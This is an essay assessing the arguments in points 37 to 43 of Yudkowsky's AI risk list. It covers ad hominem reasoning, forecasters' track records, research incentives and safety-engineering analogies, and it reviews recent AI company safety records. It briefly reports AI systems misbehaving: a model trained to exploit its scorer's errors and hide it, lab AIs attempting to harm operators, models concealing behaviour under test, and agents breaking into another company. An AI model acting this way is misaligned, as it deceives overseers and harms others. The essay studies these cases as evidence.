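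A bet about the safety field could be settled much sooner. Yudkowsky and the moderates could bet, for example, on whether an alignment method developed on one generation of models will still work, unchanged, on models two generations later. Yudkowsky might refuse because he expects such methods to keep working until models are powerful enough to be deadly. In that case, he and the moderates would make the same predictions about the field's results until then, and those results couldn't explain why he is so much more certain of doom than they are.

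## Whether the arguments are attacks on persons

In points 37 to 43, Yudkowsky relies a good deal on his low opinion of the people in the field. Whether facts about people are relevant depends on what someone is using them to prove, so it would be too quick to dismiss this as ad hominem, as a logic textbook might.

### When facts about a person matter

The philosopher Douglas Walton (2012), in *Personal attack in argumentation*, defines an ad hominem argument as one that criticises an argument by criticising the person who makes it. It may be abusive, attacking the person's character, motives or honesty, or it may appeal to their interests, as when someone dismisses a doctor's advice because the doctor profits from the treatment. Textbooks usually call the second kind circumstantial, although Walton uses that name for the complaint that people don't practise what they preach.

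People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a belief by how it came about. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician whose position on gun control may be right even though she took it only because a study showed that she would otherwise lose the election.

Klement also explains why it is hard to refute a belief by showing where it came from. Suppose someone settles yes-or-no questions with a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The toy will be right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from it removes a reason to accept the belief but gives no reason to think it false. A belief's origin gives us reason to think it false only if the process that produced it is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

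Facts about a person matter when we have only the person's word. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument in this way. If a known liar says he saw a fire, we have reason to doubt him, but if he offers a geometry proof, we can check it.

An accusation of bias can also be a fair warning. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock describes a talk in which a climate scientist said that people with much to lose from a change in policy backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock wrote to him afterwards, the scientist agreed that he meant people should examine such criticism very carefully. Hitchcock thinks this warning is legitimate, but that it would be a mistake to treat the bias as proof that the critics were wrong. He believes people make that mistake in earnest too rarely for it to belong on lists of fallacies.

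A person's faults are also relevant when the question is about the person. A builder's habit of taking on too many jobs is relevant to whether he will finish your house by June, but not to whether the wall he built last week is straight.

### The motives in point 38

In point 38, Yudkowsky writes that almost everyone in AI safety is there to work on problems where they can "appear to succeed" and publish. This would be worthless as a reply to any particular paper. Suppose a researcher picks an easy problem to get a grant, and reports finding where a model stores the names of cities. Other people can repeat the experiment, and whether they get the same result has nothing to do with her career. Until they repeat it, her motive gives them a reason to look closely, since they are taking her word for how she ran the experiment and what she left out.

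Yudkowsky uses point 38 to ask whether the field will solve the problem in time, not to refute papers. Researchers' abilities and incentives affect the answer, just as a builder's habits affect whether a house will be ready on time. The imaginary reader he answers in Section C is relying on the people in the field, so it is fair to ask how reliable they are.

Point 38 offers little evidence. In MIRI's copy it begins "It does not appear to me", and Yudkowsky names no paper, project or researcher in it. A careerist might choose a manageable problem, but so might someone who thinks that big problems get solved by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky could try to tell these motives apart by looking at what researchers do once they have secure funding and no need to publish. If most of them moved to harder problems, career incentives would be a good explanation of their earlier choices. If they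 carried on as before, they probably believed in the work.

He may not need to appeal to motive. If the lethal problems are out of reach, as he also says in point 38, the field would be failing even if everyone in it had good motives. And useful research is still useful if someone did it for a grant. So he has to show that the work is unproductive before a motive can help explain why.

Yudkowsky has given similar advice himself. In a 2008 essay, *The Genetic Fallacy*, he told readers not to expect good information about a technical issue from "sagely psychoanalyzing the personalities involved and their flawed motives", and said that technical arguments get priority. He later wrote that debate has a strict order, in which people first discuss an idea as though it had come down from the heavens on a USB stick, and only then say what is wrong with the thinking of those who believe it. A commenter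 quotes this passage under *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism*, a 2023 post that disputes whether such a rule exists.

The List partly follows this order, since the 36 technical points come first. In some of them Yudkowsky assesses a line of research. In point 25, for example, he says that graphs of where a model focuses its attention don't help if we need to know whether it was planning to kill us. But these points show at most that the problem is hard and that some methods fall short. He then turns to the motives of almost everyone in the field without discussing what most of them have produced.

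The 2023 post responded to Yudkowsky's complaint that a blogger had called him frequently and egregiously wrong before giving any examples. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had done the same to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. A defender replied that Yudkowsky's post on Gould was mainly about Gould's standing among biologists, which was less open to dispute. Several people thought that a writer may open with a harsh verdict, as with any other thesis, so long as the support follows. Others answered that many readers would see the attack but stop before reaching the support. Point 38 gives no such support, even at the end.

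### Optimists and geniuses

Point 37 is genetic reasoning, because Yudkowsky explains people's optimism by their inexperience. That inexperience is reason enough to stop relying on their optimism, since people who have never faced a problem are poor judges of how easy it is. But Yudkowsky wants everyone to become a pessimist, and inexperience would justify that only if newcomers' optimism were wrong more often than right. Klement considers processes that unreliable to be rare.

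This could be one of the rare cases, since people often do underestimate hard projects. But Yudkowsky's pattern is about young people who take on a problem "that turns out to be really quite difficult", so it leaves out everyone whose problem turned out to be manageable. James Watson was 24 when he and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. To find out how often bright-eyed newcomers are wrong, we would have to count people like Watson as well as the organisers of the Dartmouth project. Yudkowsky would say that alignment is clearly one of the difficult problems, but his reasons are the technical ones in his earlier points, which don't depend on anyone's youth.

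Point 40 is hardly an attack. The geniuses from other fields haven't made an argument about alignment that Yudkowsky could be dodging, and he is only predicting how they would do in a new job. Hitchcock discusses an older argument of this sort from Adam Smith's lectures on rhetoric. Smith inferred from the Earl of Shaftesbury's letters that the Earl had a weak body, and from the weak body that he had a weak mind. Smith's audience was meant to expect no deep abstract reasoning in Shaftesbury's books. Hitchcock thinks this kind of argument is legitimate in principle, but he finds the step from body to mind highly speculative and mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking as a counterexample.

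Yudkowsky's link between a scientist's career and their likely performance in alignment is much more plausible than Smith's. People who are used to quick, clear feedback may well do worse without it. But he gives no cases, and says only that such people "might not" do equally well and "probably" lack the rare ability he has in mind.

Rarity is also a weaker argument against hiring many people than against hiring one. If only 2 percent of eminent scientists had the ability, a funder who picked 100 of them at random would have about an 87 percent chance of getting at least one. At Yudkowsky's price of $5 million each, this would cost $500 million. He would answer that funders couldn't tell which of them was doing the good work without him standing over their shoulders. So point 40 depends on his own judgement of researchers, as point 38 does.

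### Yudkowsky's record

If we have to take Yudkowsky's word for who is competent, his record matters for the same reason a witness's does. Later in June 2022, Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, examined part of that record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on the subject. He noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him.

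Garfinkel gave six examples, which he called cherry-picked, and said a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. The two clearest are old. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

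Garfinkel gave three more examples in which he thought Yudkowsky had been overconfident, though not clearly refuted. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement having deep insights and building an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since been central to AI progress. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had important gaps, and had relied too much on a theorem about consistent preferences to predict how AIs would behave. Garfinkel's last example was that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

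Most of these are forecasts about technology, so they are only indirect evidence of whether Yudkowsky is a good judge of researchers. His confidence in his own team is more relevant. Garfinkel quotes his advice to would-be AI programmers, in which Yudkowsky said he knew people who had understood his published theory of intelligence on the first try and could fill in gaps from a few hints, but still weren't able enough to work on an AI project. He was judging people's fitness for a project that never produced the intended AI. Garfinkel, who admitted he hadn't properly read the theory, thought Yudkowsky's technical work from those years was of little clear use to AI development.

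Richard Ngo objected strongly to Garfinkel's post. He considered Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and wrote that in new fields "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most researchers with cleaner records have never made big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should defer to him more than to almost anyone else about which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that an innovative thinker's probabilities can still be unreliable, and that it matters whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5 percent or 99 percent.

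Rohin Shah, who later led DeepMind's paper on its safety plan, sided with Garfinkel on this. He understood Yudkowsky to put the chance of doom at about 99.99 percent. On that figure, work to stop a pandemic from ending humanity matters in only one world out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. Shah put the chance of doom below 50 percent, so for him the same work kept more than half its value. He also thought a representative set of alignment papers was more than 50 percent likely to help a newcomer become an effective researcher, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say less than 1 percent.

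Ngo suggested correcting for the overconfidence first and then giving Yudkowsky's whole outlook substantial weight. He applied this to Shah's example of an organisation that would try to solve Yudkowsky's health problems, assuming that its value depended mainly on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few key claims. If Yudkowsky thinks he is 90 percent likely to be right and other researchers say 10 percent, halving his figure to correct for overconfidence gives 45 percent. Giving that figure 30 percent of the weight and the other researchers' figure 70 percent yields 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10, or about 20 percent. That is twice the other researchers' figure, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely matters for grants in a field this uncertain.

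Ngo's method supports taking seriously the possibility that the safety field is unproductive, but not Yudkowsky's flat claim in point 38 that the field is making no real progress. A reader who followed Ngo's example would consider that claim worth investigating but give it a much lower probability than Yudkowsky does.

Garfinkel later conceded under his post that he had not supported his main claim well enough. He had listed Yudkowsky's mistakes without working out how to weigh them against Yudkowsky having thought about AI risk longer than almost anyone. He had also picked the first examples that came to mind, and said he might drop the one about consistent preferences. But he still defended publicly discussing the records of influential thinkers.

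Garfinkel also argued that someone may be early to an idea because they are overconfident and believe it before the evidence is in, while people who dismissed it at first and then changed their minds have given at least a little evidence of being open-minded. This counts against point 39, where Yudkowsky doubts people who needed someone else to persuade them. Garfinkel's example was Holden Karnofsky, who had been publicly sceptical of AI risk, came to take it seriously, and wrote up what he had learned from his mistake. Garfinkel still thought pioneers deserve some extra weight, all else being equal.

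### When a stated argument is enough

An obvious objection to this attention to Yudkowsky's past is that he has published his arguments and people should answer those. He defended the principle behind this objection in 2007, in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If we have only their word, we should trust the geologist far more. But if both give full technical cases that are equally good and have references that check out, the geologist has at best a small advantage.

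Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night, and while it is on there is a 90 percent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. In the same way, an expert's opinion is evidence that good arguments exist, so once we have the arguments we learn little more from the opinion. In symbols:

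P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky said this principle has limits. It applies only if we can follow the argument. An expert is also more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and judging a step may require intuitions that take decades of experience to acquire. In the comments, Hanson added that people rarely get full technical cases, and that the arguments a person presents are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought people should try to rely more on argument and less on authority wherever they can.

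The principle applies to much of the List. For example, a reader can follow the argument in point 27 about detectors of hostile thoughts, and it would be no less sound if Yudkowsky had repeatedly been wrong about nanotechnology. Citing Garfinkel's post to refute point 27 would be an ad hominem fallacy.

Point 38 gets much less protection, because most of it is a verdict with no stated grounds a reader could check. If Yudkowsky says it rests on long experience he can't put into words, which is one of the limits he allows, he is asking for the trust we give the geologist, and people can reasonably ask how his earlier judgements turned out. He can't both tell critics to ignore his record because the argument is on the page and say, as in point 40, that others can't recognise good work without him.

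### Theology

The same standard applies to critics of the pessimists. Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology, but only at the end of their essay, after replying to the arguments themselves, which is the order Yudkowsky recommends. They say that by "theological" they don't simply mean "wrong". They wouldn't use the word for belief in a flat Earth, since that belief at least starts from observation, however badly interpreted.

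They list four similarities: Yudkowsky and Soares make untestable claims, develop theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings", rely on long chains of abstract reasoning rather than observation, and explain their concepts through ambiguous stories instead of defining them. The first, third and fourth are complaints about method and would deserve an answer whoever made them. Anyone can check whether a definition is missing, for example, and Yudkowsky and Soares could supply one.

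The complaint about nonexistent beings is also partly about method. If Yudkowsky and Soares reason about an AI with no weaknesses, they should explain why a real one would have almost none. But they aren't wrong to reason about an AI that doesn't exist yet, because anyone who plans for a future technology has to do the same. Physicists did so when they checked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

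The word "theology" adds nothing to these complaints except a comparison with religion. It is also a poor name for vagueness, since medieval theologians defined their terms carefully. Barnett and colleagues also call the pessimists' conclusion "eschatological", meaning that it is about the end of the world. That is accurate, but the word would apply equally to an astronomer's conclusion that a huge asteroid was heading for Earth.

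Words like "theology" and "eschatological" bring prophets and cults to mind, and they can influence even readers who know that the comparison proves nothing. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that people's biases can make a personal attack seem effective even when they recognise that it is irrelevant. Barnett and colleagues themselves say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares by calling them religious leaders. Readers can guard against this influence by ignoring those words and judging the rest of the essay, which is most of it. Without the phrase "bright-eyed youngsters", point 37 consists of a claim about how often newcomers are wrong and one example from 1956.

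## Whether impressions of the field replace mechanisms

Even if Yudkowsky dropped every unkind phrase and were right about the people in the safety field, he would still need a mechanism, a stated chain of causes leading from their behaviour to the failure he predicts, in which everyone dies.

Suppose a city pays its bridge inspectors for each bridge they finish. The inspectors hurry, one of them misses a crack, traffic widens the crack over the winter, and the bridge falls. A sceptic can check several parts of this story, for instance whether inspectors on a fixed salary report more cracks. The story also needs a reason why nobody catches the mistake in time, because if a second inspector visits every bridge a month later, the hurrying may do no harm. Someone who says only that the inspectors don't seem to take bridges seriously may be right, but has given the city nothing to check and little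 idea what to change.

### The selection process in point 38

The nearest thing to a mechanism in points 37 to 43 is in point 38. Yudkowsky packs it into a few sentences, which come to roughly this:

1. Funders and journals reward research that visibly succeeds.
2. Researchers therefore move to problems on which they can visibly succeed.
3. Nobody can tell real progress from apparent progress, so nobody corrects them.
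4. The lethal problems stay untouched until someone builds superhuman AI.

He cites no evidence for any of these steps, but studies of other sciences support the first two. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans used millions of biomedical abstracts to trace how researchers connected one chemical with another. Few papers made risky new connections. Those that did tended to attract more citations, but not enough to make up for the chance of having nothing to publish.

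In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two groups of similarly accomplished biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, funded one group. The other had government grants with shorter review cycles and less tolerance for failure. The institute's biologists produced many more highly cited papers and explored more new topics. Scientists therefore seem to choose different work when their funders let them fail, so funders could weaken the process in point 38 by changing their grants.

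Neither study covers AI safety, where many funders give because they fear extinction and so have an unusual reason to fund long shots. Christiano's testimony that alignment researchers drift towards tractable problems is more directly relevant, and he has no obvious motive to exaggerate, since he rejects near-certain doom.

There is much less support for the claim that nobody can recognise progress. Reviewers do disagree a lot. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes some safety research, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23 percent of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. However, they agreed on most of the weak papers, and a reviewer can be sure whether a paper's method works but unsure whether the paper deserves a place at a conference.

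Alignment researchers have a harder problem, because nobody knows a large model's true goals, so they can't check whether a method for detecting them gets the right answer. One way around this is to test methods on a model that has been given a known goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who hadn't been told this to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, the only one without access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Yudkowsky could say that a planted goal in a fairly weak model is much easier to find than one that a superhuman AI is hiding. That limits what the experiment shows, but the experiment still gave the field a way to tell a method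 that works from one that doesn't, which he says the field lacks.

The last step is false if "untouched" means that nobody has tried. In point 23 of MIRI's copy of the List, Yudkowsky says the institute tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down. ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge also addresses a central problem directly. The lethal problems are unsolved, but that could be because too few people work on them or because they are hard. The process in point 38 explains only the shortage of people.

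A bigger difficulty is that nearly every science works like this. Researchers on childhood leukaemia also needed grants and publications, yet the five-year survival rate for the most common form rose from about one in ten in the early 1960s to about nine in ten today. Doctors could see which children lived, so they dropped treatments that looked promising but didn't work. Career incentives wreck a field when it has no such feedback. Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers won't get it, because the first important failure will kill everyone, but that is one of his object-level claims about AI, and without it point 38 describes faults that ordinary sciences share.

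### Alchemists and their plans

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a different mechanism in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In chapter 11 they compare alignment to alchemy, and in the supplement on warning signs they explain why safety researchers' many plans shouldn't comfort anyone. When a field is immature, all of its plans may fail. If alchemists in the year 1100 had half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, none would have worked. Nor would any of the cures for rabies that a doctor might have derived from the theory of the four humours.

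The reasoning is sound when the plans share a mistake. If six independent plans each have a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 88 percent. But if all six depend on an assumption that is only 5 percent likely to be true, the chance that any of them works is at most 5 percent, and a seventh plan of the same kind adds almost nothing. The alchemists' plans all wrongly assumed that a metal was a mixture whose ingredients they could adjust. Lead and gold are separate elements, and heating them in a furnace cannot turn one into the other.

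To apply this to alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares have to say what the plans have in common. They sort the plans into those that rely on measuring AI systems, those that hope the problem will be easy and those that leave the hard parts to AI. These approaches differ enough that one could fail while another worked. Researchers might be unable to interpret their measurements, for example, while AI systems still turned out to be honest and useful assistants. The plans might share a deeper assumption, such as that lessons from today's models will carry over to superhuman ones, but that is a claim about AI, and the field's youth doesn't show whether it is false.

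Young fields also sometimes succeed. Louis Pasteur treated a boy with a rabies vaccine in 1885, before anyone had discovered viruses. He didn't know what caused the disease, but he could try his vaccine on dogs and see which ones survived. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers usually learn through trial and error, but say that alignment researchers can't rely on it. So their argument from immaturity, like point 38, depends on the claim that there is no second try.

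In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected to a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that optimists sound like "the alchemists of old" announcing grand principles, not like engineers who respect a problem. Collier thought the optimists did respect the problem but had different beliefs about how AI would develop. People who expect gradual progress expect more than one chance to get alignment right. In a footnote, she added that the passage was wrong about alchemists, whose early modern texts were "painfully specific and process oriented". She said Isaac Newton sounded much the same whether he was writing about physics or alchemy.

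In his reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025), MIRI researcher Max Harms took Yudkowsky and Soares to be criticising people who knew particular procedures but not the general principles behind them, and whose ignorance often made them overconfident. He said they weren't criticising the alchemists' tone. He also denied that gradual progress gives people a second chance. If astronomers spotted an asteroid late, he wrote, experience with spacecraft would help, but humanity would still have only one shot at deflecting it.

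Collier replied in the comments that, in context, the passage did sound as if it was about tone. She thought Harms's version was wrong too. In the heyday of European alchemy, from about 1400 to 1700, alchemists and natural scientists were often the same people. They cared about general principles as well as procedures, and as far as she knew they were no more arrogant than other scholars. She couldn't see what they had in common with Elon Musk or Sam Altman.

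The historian and chemist Lawrence Principe, who has recreated many alchemical experiments, largely supports her about the alchemists. In *The Secrets of Alchemy* (2013), he describes people who kept careful track of their materials and reasoned from a general theory that metals consisted of "mercury" and "sulphur" in different proportions. Making gold was a sensible aim under that theory. He also dates alchemy's arrival in Latin Europe to a translation from Arabic in 1144, so most alchemists working in 1100 lived in the Islamic world. Collier's examples come from several centuries later.

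But one of Principe's experiments gives Harms some support. Principe followed a recipe for a golden glass made from antimony ore and kept failing until he tried ore from eastern Europe, which contained a little quartz that the glass needed. Whoever wrote the recipe did not know why it worked, so anyone who bought ore without quartz would have failed without learning the reason. Something similar could happen to developers whose method aligns one generation of models because of a feature that the next generation lacks.

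Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore do better to drop the remark about how alchemists sounded. Alchemists worked hard, wrote things down and had a theory, and they still could not make gold. Their failure supports the argument about shared mistakes better than the picture of boastful quacks. It also shows that the way optimists talk is a poor guide to whether their plans will work.

### The submersible

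The comparison with OceanGate includes more of the causes. David Lochridge, the director OceanGate fired in 2018, had warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that a failure could take only milliseconds, too fast for any alarm to help. He refused to authorise dives with people aboard until someone had scanned the hull for flaws. Two months later, industry experts and oceanographers wrote to the company with similar fears. After the loud bang in July 2022, the vessel made a few more deep dives without trouble, which must have been reassuring, but the layers of carbon fibre had probably begun to separate.

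Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in the same position, with instruments but no theory of what the readings mean. They write that researchers can sometimes get an AI to try to kill its operators in laboratory tests, and nobody can tell how much of this is role-play and how much is strategy. Developers can dismiss each case as probably harmless and be right most of the time. They also point out that experts could examine the submersible's wreckage and establish why it imploded, whereas after an AI disaster nobody would know what the AI had been thinking.

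Lochridge's warning deserved attention because he could explain what repeated pressure would do to the hull, and an engineer who admired the company's founder could have reached the same conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares make a comparable argument about AI, that a model which knows it is being tested might hide its behaviour, and researchers can look for that in real models. The resemblance between AI executives and a reckless submarine builder adds much less, since many entrepreneurs have ignored warnings that turned out to be mistaken, and nobody compares AI companies to them.

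### Feynman and the shuttle

People's behaviour can be excellent evidence that a technology will fail. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

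NASA's own engineers estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, while the managers above them claimed 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the firm that built the engines said 1 in 10,000, so the disagreement wasn't only between engineers and managers.

Feynman compared these figures with the record of other rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought engineers might get below 1 in 100 with special care, but probably couldn't reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal by a third of its radius, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three because the seal would have survived three times as much. Feynman compared this to claiming a safety factor of three for a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. He argued that the designers had not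 expected the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

Feynman also praised the people who checked the shuttle's software, where a separate group tested the programs as if it were an adversary of the team that wrote them. A reader can have more confidence in his criticism of the boosters because he judged the software by the same standards and approved of it. Later flights also supported the engineers' estimate of the risk. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

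Point 38 has nothing like the flight records, the separate estimates from people who knew the hardware, or the account of how a damaged seal lets gas through. Feynman knew that the shuttle had blown up, and an investigator who knows the outcome can usually find bad habits that seem to explain it. But the damage to the seals was on file before the launch, and the night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching in the cold. Someone with Feynman's access could have written much of his appendix in 1985, the year before the accident.

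Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to his method in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another part of the online supplement to their book. They write that bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said his probability of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI was maybe 5 percent, maybe 50 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who can say such things and carry on show the hallmarks of a dysfunctional engineering culture.

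Anyone can look up these public statements, so they are better evidence than Yudkowsky's impression of the safety field. But they point to a different fault from NASA's. The shuttle's managers gave a tiny figure for a large risk, whereas Amodei gives a large figure and builds the technology anyway. His figure is also a guess, as Yudkowsky and Soares say of all such estimates, because there is no record of earlier attempts to compare it with.

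They also guess that some executives don't deeply believe their own statements about extinction, because they hear no horror or grief in them. This is an impression of people's inner lives, and the case against the companies doesn't depend on it. If a company knowingly accepts a one in ten chance of catastrophe, the danger is the same whatever its chief executive feels.

### Whether attitudes predict accidents

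Psychologists have studied whether a workplace's attitude to safety predicts its accidents. They usually give workers a questionnaire about the "safety climate", with questions such as whether managers deal with reported hazards, and compare the answers with injuries. They report the result as a correlation, where 0 means the answers don't help predict injuries and −1 means a better climate perfectly predicts fewer injuries.

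*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies. The correlation between safety climate and accidents was about −0.39 when researchers averaged the answers of a whole group of workers, so differences in climate accounted for roughly 15 percent of the differences in accidents. The correlation was only about −0.14 for individual workers' own perceptions. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined which came first. An organisation's climate predicted later injuries at about −0.24, but past injuries predicted the climate slightly better, at about −0.29. Some of the link therefore exists because people who have seen accidents think worse of their employer.

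So it is reasonable to treat attitudes as evidence, though not strong evidence. The studies also support pooling many insiders' opinions rather than trusting one person's, and in the List, Yudkowsky is one person judging the field from his own experience.

Most of this research is about ordinary injuries such as falls and cuts, and major disasters can have other causes. Before an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, the company had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control. An independent panel later concluded that this was a mistake, because the rates were a poor measure of the risk of fires and explosions. Similarly, an AI company with polite, conscientious staff and few everyday incidents could still be unprepared for a system that resists control.

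### Grading the companies

Since 2022, outsiders have collected much better records of how AI companies behave. The most systematic is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators, such as whether independent experts test a model before its release. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades.

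| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The last column is the most relevant to doom. It covers the companies' strategies for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, their safety research, and their monitoring of models they use internally. No company scored above D+. Better grades in other columns can make up for a low one here, so Anthropic's overall grade also reflects a B+ for sharing information.

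The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems came close to certain danger levels. Some now say that whether they pause depends on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary safety system is eroding before governments have a lasting alternative. Anyone can compare the old pledges with the new ones, so the reviewers' finding doesn't depend on their opinion of the people involved.

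The grades themselves are partly impressions. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it admits that its focus on documents may lead it to undervalue safety culture. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company could lose credit for its policy views even if its safety work was good. But the institute publishes the evidence behind each indicator, so a reader who distrusts the grades can go through it and reach a different verdict, which isn't possible with point 38.

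### Dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Its research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The leaders also denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

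The fired researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, that summer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni thought the company was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, and he denied doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post Korbak wrote not long before he was fired, saying that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he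 was allowed to say so.

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares had already compared Lochridge's dismissal from OceanGate to the way AI companies treat concerned employees. An outsider can't yet tell whether this case fits that comparison, because a company that punishes dissent and a company whose staff really did mishandle secrets would both fire people and cite a breach of trust. It counts against OpenAI that, on Korbak's account, it wouldn't say what he had done. The case would become much better evidence in one direction or the other if OpenAI let an independent investigator read its file and publish a conclusion.

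David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the same time, makes a broader complaint. In his three and a half years there, he helped draft its framework for handling dangerous models and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an Atlantic essay, he wrote that the company sprints from one launch to the next without the care he thinks is necessary, and that the time for trial and error is over. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

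Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes Robinson as saying that OpenAI's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". This is close to what Yudkowsky says about bright-eyed youngsters in point 37, but Robinson is describing people he worked with, and he ties their optimism to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then strengthening its safeguards. Barnett and colleagues describe the same practice and credit it with making chatbots much safer. The two sides therefore agree about what OpenAI does but disagree about whether it will keep working as models become more capable, which is a question about the models.

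### Outside evaluators and a delay

Some of the companies' recent conduct is more encouraging. OpenAI wrote in the October statement quoted by Financial Express that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to embedding them. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei has since proposed that legislation provide for evaluators inside AI companies who have "employee-like access" and can judge safety practices independently.

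Such evaluators have some of the access Feynman had, since they can read internal data and question staff. They can also publish what a company might prefer to keep quiet. According to WPXI, METR's researchers reported that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speed-up came from AI itself. That is worrying news about how much time is left for safety work, and Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders find it.

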